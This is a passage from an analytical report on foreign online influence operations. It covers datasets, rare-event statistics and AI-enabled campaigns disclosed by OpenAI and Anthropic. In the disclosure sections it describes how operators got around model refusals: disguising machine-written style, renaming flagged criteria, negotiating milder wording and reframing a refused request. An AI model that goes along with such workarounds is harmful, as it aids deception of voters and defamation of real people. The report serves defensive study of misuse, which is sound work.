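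The inequality describes how a careful government would decide, but real governments misjudge these quantities. Levin estimates that an intervention usually raises the favoured side's vote share by about three percentage points. In a country's founding election, though, it lowers that share by 6.7 points on average, because neither the foreign power nor its local partner yet knows how to win there. He finds that powers still intervene in founding elections about as often as in others. They act on their own estimate of d, which can have the wrong sign. Low success may not stop them either, if Way and Casey are right that Russia got little for its efforts.

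Influence operations outside elections fit even less well. An operator may want to hurt a third country's reputation, please a superior or spend a budget. In these cases there is no result to change, so S and d no longer have a clear meaning, although cost and exposure still do.

Nobody outside a government can observe any of the five quantities directly, so a forecaster has to use substitutes, such as the policy gap for stakes, the closeness of the race for the chance of success, and trade or alliance ties for the harm of exposure. These should at least put the pairs in a rough order. If the reasoning is right, cheap AI will bring in new senders mainly where a state has a real preference about the winner, some knowledge of the country and little to lose if caught. It should bring in few states that have no quarrel with anyone. The evidence on whether it has brought in any new states has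 to come from the disclosed cases.

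## Statistical studies of online influence campaigns

Unlike Levin's election records, data on online campaigns can include any state whose campaign has been exposed. In practice, the data include few states, and most end before generative AI came into wide use.

### The Online Political Influence Efforts dataset

Diego Martin, Jacob Shapiro and Julia Ilhardt built the Online Political Influence Efforts dataset from more than 1,000 media reports and 500 research articles and reports. A foreign campaign qualifies if a state coordinates it to affect a specific part of another state's politics, it runs through media channels such as social media, and its content is designed to look like it came from inside the target country. At least three sources must support each case.

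The requirement that a campaign look local excludes open propaganda. Martin and colleagues left out Russian state media's promotion of pro-Russian stories in Serbia because they found no evidence that the outlets pretended to be Serbian. They included a Russian campaign in 13 other countries, among them Tajikistan and Latvia, because its Facebook pages hid their link to Moscow.

Requiring that a state be responsible excludes many of the campaigns that companies run for paying clients, known as influence-for-hire. In May 2019 Facebook removed a network belonging to Archimedes Group, an Israeli marketing firm that had targeted countries in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia. Researchers could not identify its clients, and its campaigns do not appear among the foreign cases.

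The 2020 edition describes each of its 76 foreign campaigns. Sorting them by sender gives six named states.

| Sender | Campaigns | Share | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 49 | 64% | United States (13), United Kingdom (4), Australia, Germany, the Netherlands, South Africa and Ukraine (2 each), 19 other countries (1 each), several countries at once (3) |
| Iran | 10 | 13% | United States (4), United Kingdom (3), Israel, Saudi Arabia and Yemen (1 each) |
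| Saudi Arabia | 4 | 5% | Several countries at once (4) |
| United Arab Emirates | 3 | 4% | Several countries at once (3) |
| China | 2 | 3% | Taiwan (1), the Chinese diaspora in several countries (1) |
| Egypt | 1 | 1% | Several countries at once (1) |
| Unidentified | 7 | 9% | United States (3), Spain (2), France and Germany (1 each) |

Martin and colleagues also mention Venezuela as a sender in their text, but six is the safer count of senders. Venezuelan accounts backed Catalan independence in 2017, but the case list gives that campaign's origin as unknown because the researchers found no evidence that the accounts worked for any government.

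The count of campaigns is less reliable than it looks. Martin and colleagues treat each combination of attacker, target and political goal as a separate campaign, so Russia's attacks on Hillary Clinton and its support for Donald Trump in the 2016 election count as two campaigns. Two of the four Russian campaigns against Britain involve the same hashtag, which opposed Theresa May's air strikes on Syria in April 2018.

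Counting directed pairs removes this double counting, but the results then depend on how a researcher treats campaigns aimed at several countries. The 57 campaigns with a named sender and a single target country reduce to 32 pairs: 26 from Russia, five from Iran and one from China. This count excludes Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and Egypt, because all eight of their campaigns addressed several countries at once. If a forecaster counts every audience instead, one Saudi campaign yields at least eight pairs, more than all of Iran's single-country campaigns combined, so Saudi Arabia can look like either a minor sender or a major one.

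The list of known senders also changes as older campaigns are discovered. The 2020 edition added 23 campaigns to the earlier 53. Of those 23, 20 had begun before 2019 and only about half were Russian. Seven of the additions followed from Facebook's removal of accounts from Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates on 1 August 2019 and the reporting that followed. Those seven include every Emirati and Egyptian case, although Martin and colleagues date both countries' campaigns about Libya to 2013. A forecast made in July 2019 from the known senders would have missed two governments that had been active for about six years.

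The number of new campaigns rose from four in 2013 to 18 in 2017, then fell to 13 in 2018 and three in 2019, all three Russian. Shapiro, Martin and Ilhardt (2020), in *Political Influence Through Social Media Is Growing, But Slowly*, called the fall promising. Part of the fall is probably because the newest campaigns have had the least time to be discovered. But a later edition of the dataset, described in *Introducing the Online Political Influence Efforts dataset*, has only two more foreign campaigns, so either the fall was partly real or the search for cases slowed down.

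Shapiro and colleagues also argued that something must be holding governments back, because many have the means to run fake accounts and would like to shape American politics. If the means were already widespread in 2019 and only six identified governments used them abroad, the cost of producing content, which AI lowers, was probably not the main obstacle. That fits the cost-benefit inequality, in which cheaper content changes few decisions.

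### Why ordinary regression fails on rare events

Campaigns occur between very few pairs of states. If each of the dataset's 78 foreign campaigns had started in a different directed pair and year, about one pair-year in 4,600 over ten years would include the start of a campaign.

Researchers usually model yes-or-no outcomes with logistic regression, which assumes that the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), equals a + bx. Here p is the probability of a campaign, x is a predictor such as regime type, and a and b are estimated by choosing the values that make the observed data most probable. When the data include few campaigns, the method tends to exaggerate b, and if every campaign falls on one side of the predictor, b has no finite estimate.

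The online data have this shape. The usual indices rate all six named senders as autocracies. Suppose, with invented but realistic numbers, that six of 100 autocracies run campaigns and none of 90 democracies does. The lower the probability the regression assigns to democracies, the better it fits those 90 cases. The best fit is a probability of zero, which makes b infinite. In practice, the software reports an extremely large number or produces no estimate.

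The statistician David Firth proposed a correction that multiplies the likelihood (the probability of the observed data) by a penalty. The penalty is the square root of the determinant of the information matrix, which measures how precisely the data determine the coefficients. With a single yes-or-no predictor, it simplifies to √(p(1 − p)) for each group, which shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1. The table shows the penalty's effect for the 90 democracies.

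| Assumed probability for a democracy | Likelihood of 90 noes | Likelihood × penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.162 | 0.023 |
| 1% | 0.405 | 0.040 |
| 0.55% | 0.609 | 0.045 |
| 0.1% | 0.914 | 0.029 |
| 0.01% | 0.991 | 0.010 |

The ordinary likelihood keeps rising as the estimated probability for democracies falls to zero. With the penalty, it peaks at a probability of about 0.55%. In this simple case, the penalty is equivalent to adding half a yes and half a no to each group. The autocracies then have 6.5 yeses and 94.5 noes and the democracies have 0.5 and 90.5, so an autocracy's odds of running a campaign are about 12 times a democracy's.

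The ratio of 12 is usable but fragile, because the democracies' count consists entirely of the added half-case. If researchers exposed one democratic government's campaign, the ratio would fall to about four. The correction also pulls probabilities slightly towards one half. In the example it predicts 6.9 senders when there were six, an overshoot of 15%, which matters if the forecast will be scored on its probabilities.

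Firth's method also can't correct for Russia's weight in the data. Russia ran 49 of the 69 campaigns that have a named sender, or 71%. Any trait that sets Russia apart will therefore look like a predictor of influence operations, whether it is autocracy, a seat on the UN Security Council or something irrelevant such as long winters. Telling these traits apart would require data on more senders. Adding thousands of country pairs with no campaigns between them, such as Bhutan and Paraguay, doesn't help.

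### Kohn's models

Kohn used Firth's method on the 78 cases to test hypotheses about the sender's motive, the sender's capability and the target's vulnerability to influence. The predictors describe the sender, the target and their foreign-policy dealings, and only the dealings are likely to change fast enough to help much in predicting when a campaign will happen.

Kohn reports in the abstract that the analysis identified characteristics that affect the decision, but does not name them there. The robustness checks deal with doubtful cases, missing cases and alternative measures of the variables that change over time. Kohn also had to decide which countries each multi-country campaign targeted, and that choice could change the results considerably, given its effect on Saudi Arabia's share of the pairs.

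The thesis uses a decision tree alongside the regression. A decision tree is a model that splits the data by a series of yes-or-no questions. A hypothetical tree might first separate out the sender-target pairs in which the sender's democracy score is below 0.3, then split those by whether relations with the target worsened in the past year. The forecast for a new pair is the share of yes outcomes in the group it falls into. Trees can pick up combinations that a simple regression misses, such as when worsening relations matter only if the sender is an autocracy.

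Decision trees easily memorise small samples. A tree with three layers of questions splits the 78 campaigns into up to eight groups, with about ten campaigns in each. A tree with six layers has up to 64 groups, with barely one campaign in each, so its forecasts only describe individual cases. Kohn includes trees of other depths, which is the right precaution. But even a shallow tree will probably use one of its first questions to separate Russia from all other states, and its forecasts would then mostly repeat the persistence baseline.

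Kohn then combines the two models' predictions and lists the most probable campaigns, ranked by Euclidean (straight-line) distance. Presumably each pair's two probabilities are its coordinates on a graph. If the distance is measured from zero, a pair with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3 ties with a pair at 0.5 and 0, since both are 0.5 away. A pair with very different probabilities from the two models could therefore rank as high as a pair with similar ones.

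A ranked list of named pairs is much more useful than a coefficient to a government that wants to prepare. It is also easy to check, because the fitted cases end in 2020 and anyone could score the list against campaigns disclosed since then, including AI-enabled ones. This would test the model better than any of the robustness checks, because a model can pass every check on its own data and still forecast badly.

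### Data on targets and timing

The preprint *Hacking elections* (2026) examines 85 cyber-enabled foreign attacks on elections and electoral systems between 2014 and 2020 to find out what makes a country more or less vulnerable. The attacks hit 34 countries, an average of 2.5 each. These countries differ widely in power, wealth and type of government, which suggests that no single trait distinguishes the targets.

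The preprint groups influence operations with denial-of-service attacks, which knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic. The two probably need different forecasts, because badly protected election servers attract hackers but are weak evidence of whether a country's voters will believe a fake newspaper. Comparing the 34 countries with one another could show why some suffered more attacks than others, but explaining why the rest of the world suffered none requires data on elections that nobody attacked.

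The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, started from a full list of votes. Martin and colleagues report that it examined 97 elections and 31 referendums in democracies between November 2016 and April 2019 and found evidence of foreign interference in 20 countries. If one vote was affected in each of those countries, the rate would be about 16% of all votes examined. That is close to Levin's one in eight for elections up to 2014, although the institute considered every possible sender and Levin considered only two.

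The most detailed data on timing come from Springman, Adiguzel and colleagues (2024), in *Foreign Influence by Authoritarian Governments*. They tracked reports of Russian and Chinese influence in 62 aid-receiving countries, month by month, from 2012 to 2024. They collected more than 100 million articles in nearly 40 languages, 81% of them from newspapers in those countries. They translated the articles into English and sorted them into 22 types of event, using a language model trained on hand-labelled articles.

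Only a few of these types, such as media campaigns, intelligence operations and cyber operations, resemble covert influence operations. The researchers count any action by one government to influence another's policies, including state visits, trade agreements and joint military exercises.

The main test concerns Russia's behaviour before it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. It uses change-point analysis, which looks for the month when the average level of a series shifts. For example, if a country's press carried about four reports a month of Russian diplomacy until August and nine a month from September, September would be the change point. In the six months before the invasion, Russia sharply increased its use of diplomacy, economic power and hard power in a wide range of countries. The extra diplomacy and economic effort went to countries that were not already close partners.

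This is the best evidence in these studies that a sender's activity changes before a major event and not only after it. But the three tools whose use changed are mostly open ones, and the analysis was done when the date of the war was already known. An analyst watching in September 2021 would have needed a few more months of data to tell a real shift from a busy month. Newspapers may also have written more about Russia because its troops were massing on Ukraine's border, which would raise the count without any change in Russian diplomacy.

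*Resurgent Authoritarian Influence* (Springman, Beger and Wibbels, 2023) presents an earlier version of the data, along with forecasts. The researchers found that they could forecast activity accurately in many countries, especially activity by Russia. They forecast the level of reported influence, most of it routine, and a series like that probably resembles its own recent past. They note that governments often use these tools sporadically, in response to events such as a political crisis in an important country, and a forecast based on past levels would miss those uses.

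The data also can't help predict which states will act, because Russia and China are the only senders in them. They leave out the most common targets too. Of Russia's 46 single-country campaigns in the Online Political Influence Efforts dataset, 32 targeted rich countries that don't receive aid, including 13 that targeted the United States.

Newer counts have a similar limit. *Louder and louder on the western front* uses a tracker kept by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank, and reports at least 188 Russian incidents since 2022, 57 Iranian and 49 Chinese. ISD acknowledges that more countries interfere abroad, but it tracks only these three, so the tracker can show only how they rank against each other. Their order is the same as before 2020, but Russia's share of the three countries' total is lower (64%, against 80% in the 2020 edition of the influence efforts data) and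 China's is higher (17%, against 3%). China may have become more active, or the difference may arise because ISD counts all kinds of hostile activity and not just influence campaigns.

Fulde Hardy (2024) describes two narrower collections. Disinfodex is a database of platforms' disclosures and the accompanying investigators' reports, and Interference 2020 tracked allegations of foreign interference in the 2020 American election. Both record only exposed campaigns, so they can add cases to a forecast but not the pairs of states without known campaigns that a model needs for comparison.

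### Regime type, rivalry and encirclement in the online data

The online data only weakly support regime type as a predictor of who acts. If senders came at random from a world in which half the states are autocracies, the chance that all six senders would be autocracies is about 1.6%. But a forecast naming all 100 autocracies in the earlier example would catch all six senders and be wrong about the other 94 states, a recall of 100% and a precision of 6%.

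The definition also skews the result slightly, because it counts a ruling party's campaign as the state's own in an autocracy but usually not in a democracy. This mostly affects domestic campaigns, such as those of India's governing party, which Martin and colleagues left out.

A narrower trait, running covert campaigns against one's own citizens, identifies foreign senders with higher precision. Martin and colleagues suspect that Russia and China learned at home before they went abroad. The 2020 edition lists 18 governments that ran domestic campaigns, and three of them (Russia, China and Saudi Arabia) are among the six foreign senders. Predicting foreign senders from domestic campaigns would therefore have a precision of 17% and a recall of 50%. Iran, Egypt and the Emirates are missing from the domestic list, but at least one of them very likely manipulates opinion at home, in which case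 the true precision and recall are higher.

Most of the senders targeted rivals. Iran's single-country campaigns targeted the United States, Britain, Israel and Saudi Arabia, and its campaign in Yemen also attacked the Saudis. China targeted Taiwan. The Saudi and Emirati governments each ran a campaign to isolate Qatar during their 2017 dispute with it, and both joined Egypt in backing the Libyan general Khalifa Haftar. Martin and colleagues found no clear proof that the three coordinated. It seems that one regional dispute can lead several friendly governments to run campaigns at once, so a forecaster should not treat their sender-target pairs as independent.

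Russia only partly fits this pattern. Six of its 26 single-country targets are in Africa (Libya, Sudan, South Africa, the Central African Republic, Madagascar and Mozambique), and in most of these it supported the government or a friendly candidate. Companies linked to Yevgeny Prigozhin, the businessman behind the Wagner mercenary group, had mining deals in the region, and Wagner was active in four of the six countries. Mining deals and Wagner's presence would have predicted these targets better than hostility would.

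Even where rivalry fits, the evidence is partly circular, because attribution sometimes relies on motive. Martin and colleagues blame Russia for a campaign against Macedonia's 2018 referendum on changing its name, while noting that no one could definitively tie it to the Russian state and that it suited the Kremlin's agenda. They say much the same about some Emirati and Saudi campaigns. In a model that includes such cases, motive will naturally appear to predict campaigns. Dropping them would make the test fairer.

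None of these datasets measures perceived encirclement, so they can't be used to test that explanation. The content of the campaigns does give some indirect evidence on the related regime-survival argument. If that argument is right, many campaigns should inflame both sides of a debate or attack public institutions. Martin and colleagues found that nearly three-quarters of foreign campaigns tried to persuade people towards one side of an issue, while 12% tried to polarise and 17% to undermine institutions. This pattern fits better with governments seeking a particular policy or candidate than with governments trying to wreck democracy in general, although defaming a democratic leader can serve both purposes.

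Some Russian campaigns do concern NATO expansion, which is what encirclement usually means in Moscow. Russian accounts tried to keep Macedonia out of the alliance, and Russian trolls told Finns that joining would end their independence. In Sweden, misleading media reports portrayed NATO as an aggressor and Russia as besieged by hostile Western governments. This image of a besieged Russia was part of the propaganda, which makes encirclement hard to measure from official speeches. Talk of encirclement might increase simply because a campaign is under way.

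## AI-enabled operations disclosed by developers and platforms

Most public information about AI-enabled influence operations comes from threat reports, in which an AI developer or a platform describes misuse that it found and stopped. Platforms see the finished posts and the accounts that spread them, while developers see earlier stages, because operators ask their chatbots to draft articles, translate a manager's instructions or polish a report on last month's results. Developers can't follow the material once it leaves the chatbot, so investigators at Anthropic search the internet for matching text and rely on outside researchers.

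OpenAI published its first report on influence operations in May 2024. The operations had ties to Russia, China, Iran and Israel, according to Michigan Public's *In a first, OpenAI removes influence operations* (2024). By October 2025 OpenAI had reported more than 40 abusive networks, a total that includes scammers and hackers.

### The disclosed foreign operations

The table below covers OpenAI's first report, its five reports from October 2025 to October 2026, and Anthropic's report of September 2026. It omits OpenAI's reports in between, Anthropic's 2025 reports, and everything from Google, Microsoft and Meta, so its 22 entries are a minimum. For example, it leaves out an influence-for-hire network that Anthropic exposed in 2025. OpenAI recognised the people behind that network as the ones it had banned in 2024, in a case it called A2Z.

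The table also leaves out scams, hacking, surveillance and campaigns that stayed within one country. These exclusions remove two of the nine influence cases in Anthropic's 2026 report. In one, an operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to write fake news favouring the Awami League, which has been out of power since 2024. In the other, a Kenyan marketer produced tweets in batches of 50, many praising the energy minister.

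Leaving out surveillance cases affects China most. None of Anthropic's nine influence cases came from China, but its surveillance chapter describes a Chinese operator who mainly tried to recruit informants among Uyghurs in Syria and also planned to use bots and mass complaints against Uyghur journalists abroad. If Anthropic had put this case in its influence chapter, its influence count would have included a Chinese case.

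In the last column, "firm" means the publisher named the organisation behind the operation without hedging. "Likely" means the publisher hedged. "Origin only" means it gave one or more countries without settling on an organisation. The September 2026 rows come from Anthropic and the rest from OpenAI.

| Disclosed | Origin | Operation | Target | Who ran it | What AI did | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
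| May 2024 | Russia | Doppelganger and others | Probably Ukraine, Moldova and the Baltic states | Unknown | Part of the content | Origin only |
| May 2024 | China | Spamouflage | Critics of the Chinese government | Unknown | Part of the content | Origin only |
| May 2024 | Iran | International Union of Virtual Media | No country given | The organisation of that name | Part of the content | Likely |
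| May 2024 | Israel | Zero Zeno | India, among others | Stoic, a company | Articles, comments, fake personas | Firm |
| Oct 2024, again Oct 2025 | Russia | Stop News | French-speaking Africa, United Kingdom | Apparently a marketing company | Articles, images, video scripts | Origin only |
| Oct 2025 | China | Nine—emdash Line | Philippines, United States, perhaps Vietnam | Unknown | Posts, research, advice on TikTok | Origin only |
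| Feb 2026 | Pakistan, Armenia, Uruguay and others | Trolling Stone | Argentina | A for-hire operator and Russian speakers, client unknown | Articles, translation, comments | Origin only |
| Feb 2026 | Russia | No Bell | South Africa, Ghana, Kenya, Angola | Unknown | Long articles, posts | Origin only |
| Feb 2026 | Russia | Fish Food | English and Spanish speakers | Rybar, a Telegram and X network | Posts, translation, batches of comments | Likely |
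| Feb 2026 | China | "Cyber special operations" | Japan, Chinese dissidents abroad | Law enforcement | Edited progress reports | Likely |
| June 2026 | China | Data Center Bandwagon | United States, overseas Chinese | A technology company serving provincial governments | Comments, images, code, work reports | Likely |
| June 2026 | China | Tech and Tariffs | United States, Taiwan, Italy, Japan | Unknown | Comments, cartoons | Origin only |
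| Aug 2026 | Russia | International Burke Institute | Germany, United States, France, Poland, Turkey | Unknown | Posts, replies, logos | Origin only |
| Sept 2026 | Russia | Radio Lengo Songo | Central African Republic | Politology, under the foreign intelligence service | Scripts, staff contracts, forgeries | Firm |
| Sept 2026 | Russia | State media desks | Latin America, Moldova | State media staff and a contractor | Articles, captions, voiceovers | Firm |
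| Sept 2026 | Iran | Three propaganda institutions | Speakers of Arabic, Urdu, Malay, Spanish and English | State bodies | Plans, manuals, personas, posts | Firm |
| Sept 2026 | United Arab Emirates | Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | UN bodies, European Parliament, Sudan | Government officials | Reports, testimony, personal files | Firm |
| Sept 2026 | France | About 70 fake news sites | United States, Brazil, DR Congo | LKM Company, client unknown | Articles in about 20 languages | Firm |
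| Sept 2026 | Turkey | Election platform | Malaysia | BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, client unknown | Software, fake news, dossiers | Firm |
| Sept 2026 | Iranian exiles | Impersonation network | Iran and its diaspora | People's Mojahedin Organization | Live chats, avatars, posts | Likely |
| Oct 2026 | Russia | Dark Clark | Argentina, Bolivia, Ecuador, Peru | Unknown, possibly Politology | Forged leaks, audio scripts, staff reports | Origin only |
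| Oct 2026 | Iran | Bogus Bylines | Readers of about a dozen outlets worldwide | Unknown, resembled a firm for hire | Edited articles, pitches, comments | Origin only |

The May 2024 rows have the weakest support. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, gives a single list of targets for all of that month's operations (Ukraine, Moldova, the Baltic states and the United States), so matching Ukraine, Moldova and the Baltic states to Russia is an inference. The database also lists the Israeli government as an alleged deployer, but KQED names only the company Stoic, which Meta banned from its platforms.

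Only six of the 22 entries meet the strict test for a state-linked operation: the radio station, the state media desks, the Iranian institutions, the Emirati campaign, the Chinese "cyber special operations" and the data centre campaign. The two Chinese attributions are hedged. Ten entries list only an origin. The other six name a company, a media network or a political movement without showing that a government directed it.

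The state media entry qualifies because of its disguised Telegram channel for Latin America. Its Moldovan part is harder to classify, because Sputnik and RIA Novosti are openly Russian. According to Anthropic, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used Claude to write Russian-language articles, which ran in several outlets so that the story looked independently confirmed. The former editor also spread invented claims about President Maia Sandu before the September 2025 parliamentary election. Some of the outlets had known owners, but readers could not see that they were coordinating to repeat the same story.

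### The radio station in Bangui

Radio Lengo Songo broadcasts in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic. All Eyes on Wagner, an investigative project, reported that the mercenary group Wagner created and funded the station in 2017, years before chatbots could write radio scripts. Anthropic removed the account of a Russian speaker in Bangui whom it judged to be the local media coordinator for Politology, the Wagner offshoot now under Russia's foreign intelligence service.

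This operator chose the topics and talking points, most of them favourable to Russia, Wagner and the Central African government and hostile to France and the local opposition. Claude turned them into scripts, briefings, graphics and posts. The operator told it to avoid formatting habits that give away machine-written text, so that most of the output read like a local journalist's work. To get material onto the national broadcaster as well, the operators offered places on a Russian training programme for foreign journalists in exchange for airtime.

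Much of the work was personnel management. Claude drafted employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent", along with job descriptions and a procedure for dismissing staff after three strikes. The operator scored employees' articles against political criteria and asked Claude whom to keep or fire. When Claude flagged the political weighting, the operator gave the criteria neutral names and kept using them.

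The operator also kept files on opposition politicians and forged documents from the gendarmerie and the defence ministry. Claude refused one request, to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them, and the operator used anonymous sources instead.

This is one of the strongest attributions in the table because it rests on more than the prompts. Anthropic began its review after a tip from INPACT and All Eyes on Wagner, whose reporting independently confirmed who the people in the network were. The case also suggests that AI may replace only a small part of an operation. Politology still needed a frequency, a staff, and relations with the president's office and the national broadcaster, most of which it had before it began using Claude.

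### Two companies with unknown clients

LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France, ran about 70 websites that looked like independent local newsrooms. It registered the domains within ten weeks in mid-2025, gave each site a matching X account and added more than 250 fake accounts to comment on the stories. Anthropic counted at least 8,913 articles. Claude wrote some from scratch and rewrote others from real journalism, sometimes slanting one story in opposite political directions for different audiences. Every request specified the same data format, an exact length and three or four internal links, so that software could publish the articles directly and the sites would rise in search rankings.

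The sites focused on the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo, and their political positions varied by country. Anthropic concluded that the agency wrote for whoever was paying. The best clue to a client concerns Congo's conflict with Rwanda. On 11 September 2025 the sites published almost identical articles about it within three minutes, and most of the fake accounts that followed the network on X in the first weeks had ties to Congo. The 318 articles on Congo mostly supported its government, especially on mineral deals, but they made up less than 4% of the output. Anthropic could not identify any customer and found no evidence that a government directed the work.

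BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, sold a more elaborate product, a platform for manipulating elections, mainly in Malaysia. Its developers built the platform with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and loaded it with census data and millions of voter records to profile all 222 parliamentary constituencies, focusing on divisions over race, religion and royalty. The platform also controlled more than 1,000 fake X accounts, which imitated ordinary users for a while before joining a campaign. A dashboard let operators choose how many artificial views each target should receive.

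One request was for a million artificial views on the account of Malaysia's prime minister. The request is not evidence that he commissioned the work or knew about it. Anthropic found that the company was pursuing a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, but did not find that it got one.

The platform had its own news outlet, Malaysia Pulse, which published rewritten Malaysian journalism under invented names. It also republished articles from Xinhua, CGTN, Sputnik and other Chinese and Russian state-aligned outlets without attribution. This could be a sign of a foreign sponsor, but copying state media is also an easy way to fill a website. The operators then prepared dossiers accusing an opposition politician and several civil-society groups of wrongdoing, but Claude's own research found no support for the accusations. Claude identified one dossier as material for political defamation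 and refused some of the work. The operators then negotiated milder wording.

Both companies are a problem for any forecast that starts from the sender's features. Turkey's regime, rivalries and sense of encirclement would not have pointed an analyst to Malaysia. It would have been more useful to know who in Malaysia had a motive and a budget, and which firms were looking for customers. The sender in this pair has to stay blank until somebody identifies the client.

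### Chinese accounts on data centres and tariffs

In June 2026, OpenAI disclosed two Chinese clusters whose users wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese and reached ChatGPT through VPNs, because the company does not offer it in China. The first cluster posed as Americans who blamed data centres for rising household electricity bills. Its users drew on real news, for example by asking for comic strips based on a regional newspaper's reporting of higher prices in a power grid's capacity auction. Fake accounts on X posted the results next to links to genuine articles.

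The same users also targeted Chinese critics abroad. They asked ChatGPT to write insults about Li Ying, a dissident known online as Teacher Li, but it refused. They posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students, mothers and clerks, to urge a YouTuber to have a former Chinese police officer talk about American policy failures. They also used ChatGPT to edit their work reports, one of which analysed in detail how to keep fake Facebook accounts from being detected. OpenAI judged that the users were probably the social media team of a private technology company working for provincial governments.

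The second cluster criticised American tariffs and accused Washington of seeking technological dominance. Its users asked for cartoons of President Trump and specified that Xi Jinping must not appear. Their other requests concerned protests, petitioners and crowd movements in Shanghai, which suggested a link to China's public security system. One user described the accounts as a "water army", a common Chinese term for massed fake commenters. OpenAI could not establish which institution the accounts belonged to.

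From late 2025, fake X accounts also targeted OpenAI, falsely complaining that their ChatGPT data had been exposed. ChatGPT does not appear to have written any of those posts. OpenAI connected the accounts to the tariff cluster because they repeatedly amplified its posts, and because accounts from both groups once quoted the same unrelated tweet within a few hours of each other. That evidence is reasonable but circumstantial. OpenAI was also investigating an attack on itself, and it needs data centres, which gives it a reason to stress foreign involvement in the opposition to them. However, it described the debate over data centres as legitimate and reported no evidence that the posts had spread beyond the operation's own accounts.

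The industries a state targets may help with forecasting. In 2022 a Chinese network attacked Lynas, an Australian company planning a rare-earths plant in Texas, and later two North American rare-earths firms. OpenAI noted that China's 2021 five-year plan had prioritized high-end rare-earth materials, and that the posts about OpenAI appeared just after the Communist Party gave AI similar status for the next plan. Two examples are weak evidence of a pattern, and a plan that lists many industries would match many targets in hindsight. But the plans are public and dated, so an analyst could at least list the likely industries in advance.

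### What AI did in the other cases

In *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026), OpenAI gave the name Dark Clark to the Russian operation behind the fake Latin American research centre, after the centre's invented head, Mia Clark. The operators used ChatGPT to update their bosses, as Huo (2026) reported in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*. Those updates discussed pay scales, hiring and firing, according to Johnson (2026) in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, and were the main reason OpenAI concluded that the Russians ran the centre and were not just observing it.

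Most of the deception in Dark Clark used familiar methods. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) described operatives who impersonated government officials and tricked schools into holding events that could serve as anti-Ukrainian propaganda. OpenAI, quoted by Antoniuk, said both October cases "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age" and that AI had made some of the work easier.

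State institutions used AI in much the same way. The three Iranian bodies in Anthropic's report had Claude write doctrine manuals, campaign plans and target lists that would otherwise have needed a staffed office. One belongs to the culture ministry, another operates from a seminary in Mashhad, and the third is a cultural observatory. During the 2026 war with the United States and Israel, the observatory's operator attributed false claims to the American research institutes CSIS, Brookings and RAND.

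The Emirati operator gave Claude a standing instruction file that described the mission as dismantling the Muslim Brotherhood worldwide. Claude then helped produce human rights reports for a front group that had copied the identity of a real Swiss organisation. It also helped produce personal files on 18 members of the European Parliament and prominent journalists, and testimony about Sudan for two speakers at the UN Human Rights Council. The instructions for the speeches ruled out any mention of the Emirates. Anthropic linked the work, with high confidence, to government officials.

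In the exile network, people working for the media of the People's Mojahedin, an Iranian opposition movement, had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then write to his contacts in his voice. Anthropic believes the contacts did not know they were being deceived. The operators also analysed nearly 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. This would have been much harder without AI, because a human impostor could learn to imitate one person but would need a team to keep up the imitation with many contacts while profiling them.

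A refusal by one company's model does not necessarily stop an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user associated with Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the user later asked it to edit progress reports suggesting that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The reports described at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run AI models, especially Chinese ones. OpenAI found online activity consistent with some of the tactics, but much of the account comes from the user, who was reporting on their own side's success.

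Operators also combine AI tools from different companies. The person behind No Bell, a Russian operation in Africa, used ChatGPT to write image prompts for Google's Gemini. According to OpenAI, Stop News, another Russian operation there, appears to have used ChatGPT for scripts and other companies' models for a synthetic newsreader. A developer that sees only one of these steps may well underestimate the operation.

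### The Breakout Scale

Anthropic and OpenAI both describe impact with the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo devised for the Brookings Institution before he joined OpenAI. It has six categories and measures how far content travels from where operators first posted it. The table gives 14 ratings that the two companies published between October 2025 and October 2026 for operations in the longer table.

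| Category | Meaning | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | Tech and Tariffs |
| 2 | Several platforms or communities, with no real spread beyond them | Stop News, Nine—emdash Line, the French sites, the Malaysian platform, the exile network |
| 3 | Several platforms, with some spread to real audiences | International Burke Institute (low end), Iranian institutions, Emirati campaign |
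| 4 | Mainstream media carry the content | Trolling Stone and No Bell (both low end), Radio Lengo Songo, Bogus Bylines |
| 5 | Prominent people or institutions amplify or respond to it | Dark Clark |
| 6 | It leads to a policy change or other concrete action, or calls for violence | None |

Johnson wrote that few of the campaigns OpenAI tracks rise above category 1 or 2. That may describe the company's whole record, but five of its eight ratings here are category 3 or higher. Johnson also called the October 2026 cases the first high-impact campaigns OpenAI had reported, although the company had put two campaigns at the low end of category 4 in February. The campaigns' reach may be growing, or the companies may be publishing their more striking cases. Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel ones.

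The categories do not measure audience size. OpenAI put Stop News in category 2, although one of its TikTok videos had 63,300 views and the videos on a related YouTube channel had about 255,000 in total. It put Trolling Stone in category 4. That operation defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. Its typical Facebook post drew fewer than ten reactions, but regional news sites published some of its articles. OpenAI could not confirm how the sites came to accept them.

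Ratings can also change with the evidence. OpenAI first put Stop News in category 3 because British websites appeared to have formed partnerships with it. OpenAI lowered the rating after VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, and other researchers showed that the operators had probably exploited technical flaws to add content without the sites' knowledge.

### How much real audience the operations reached

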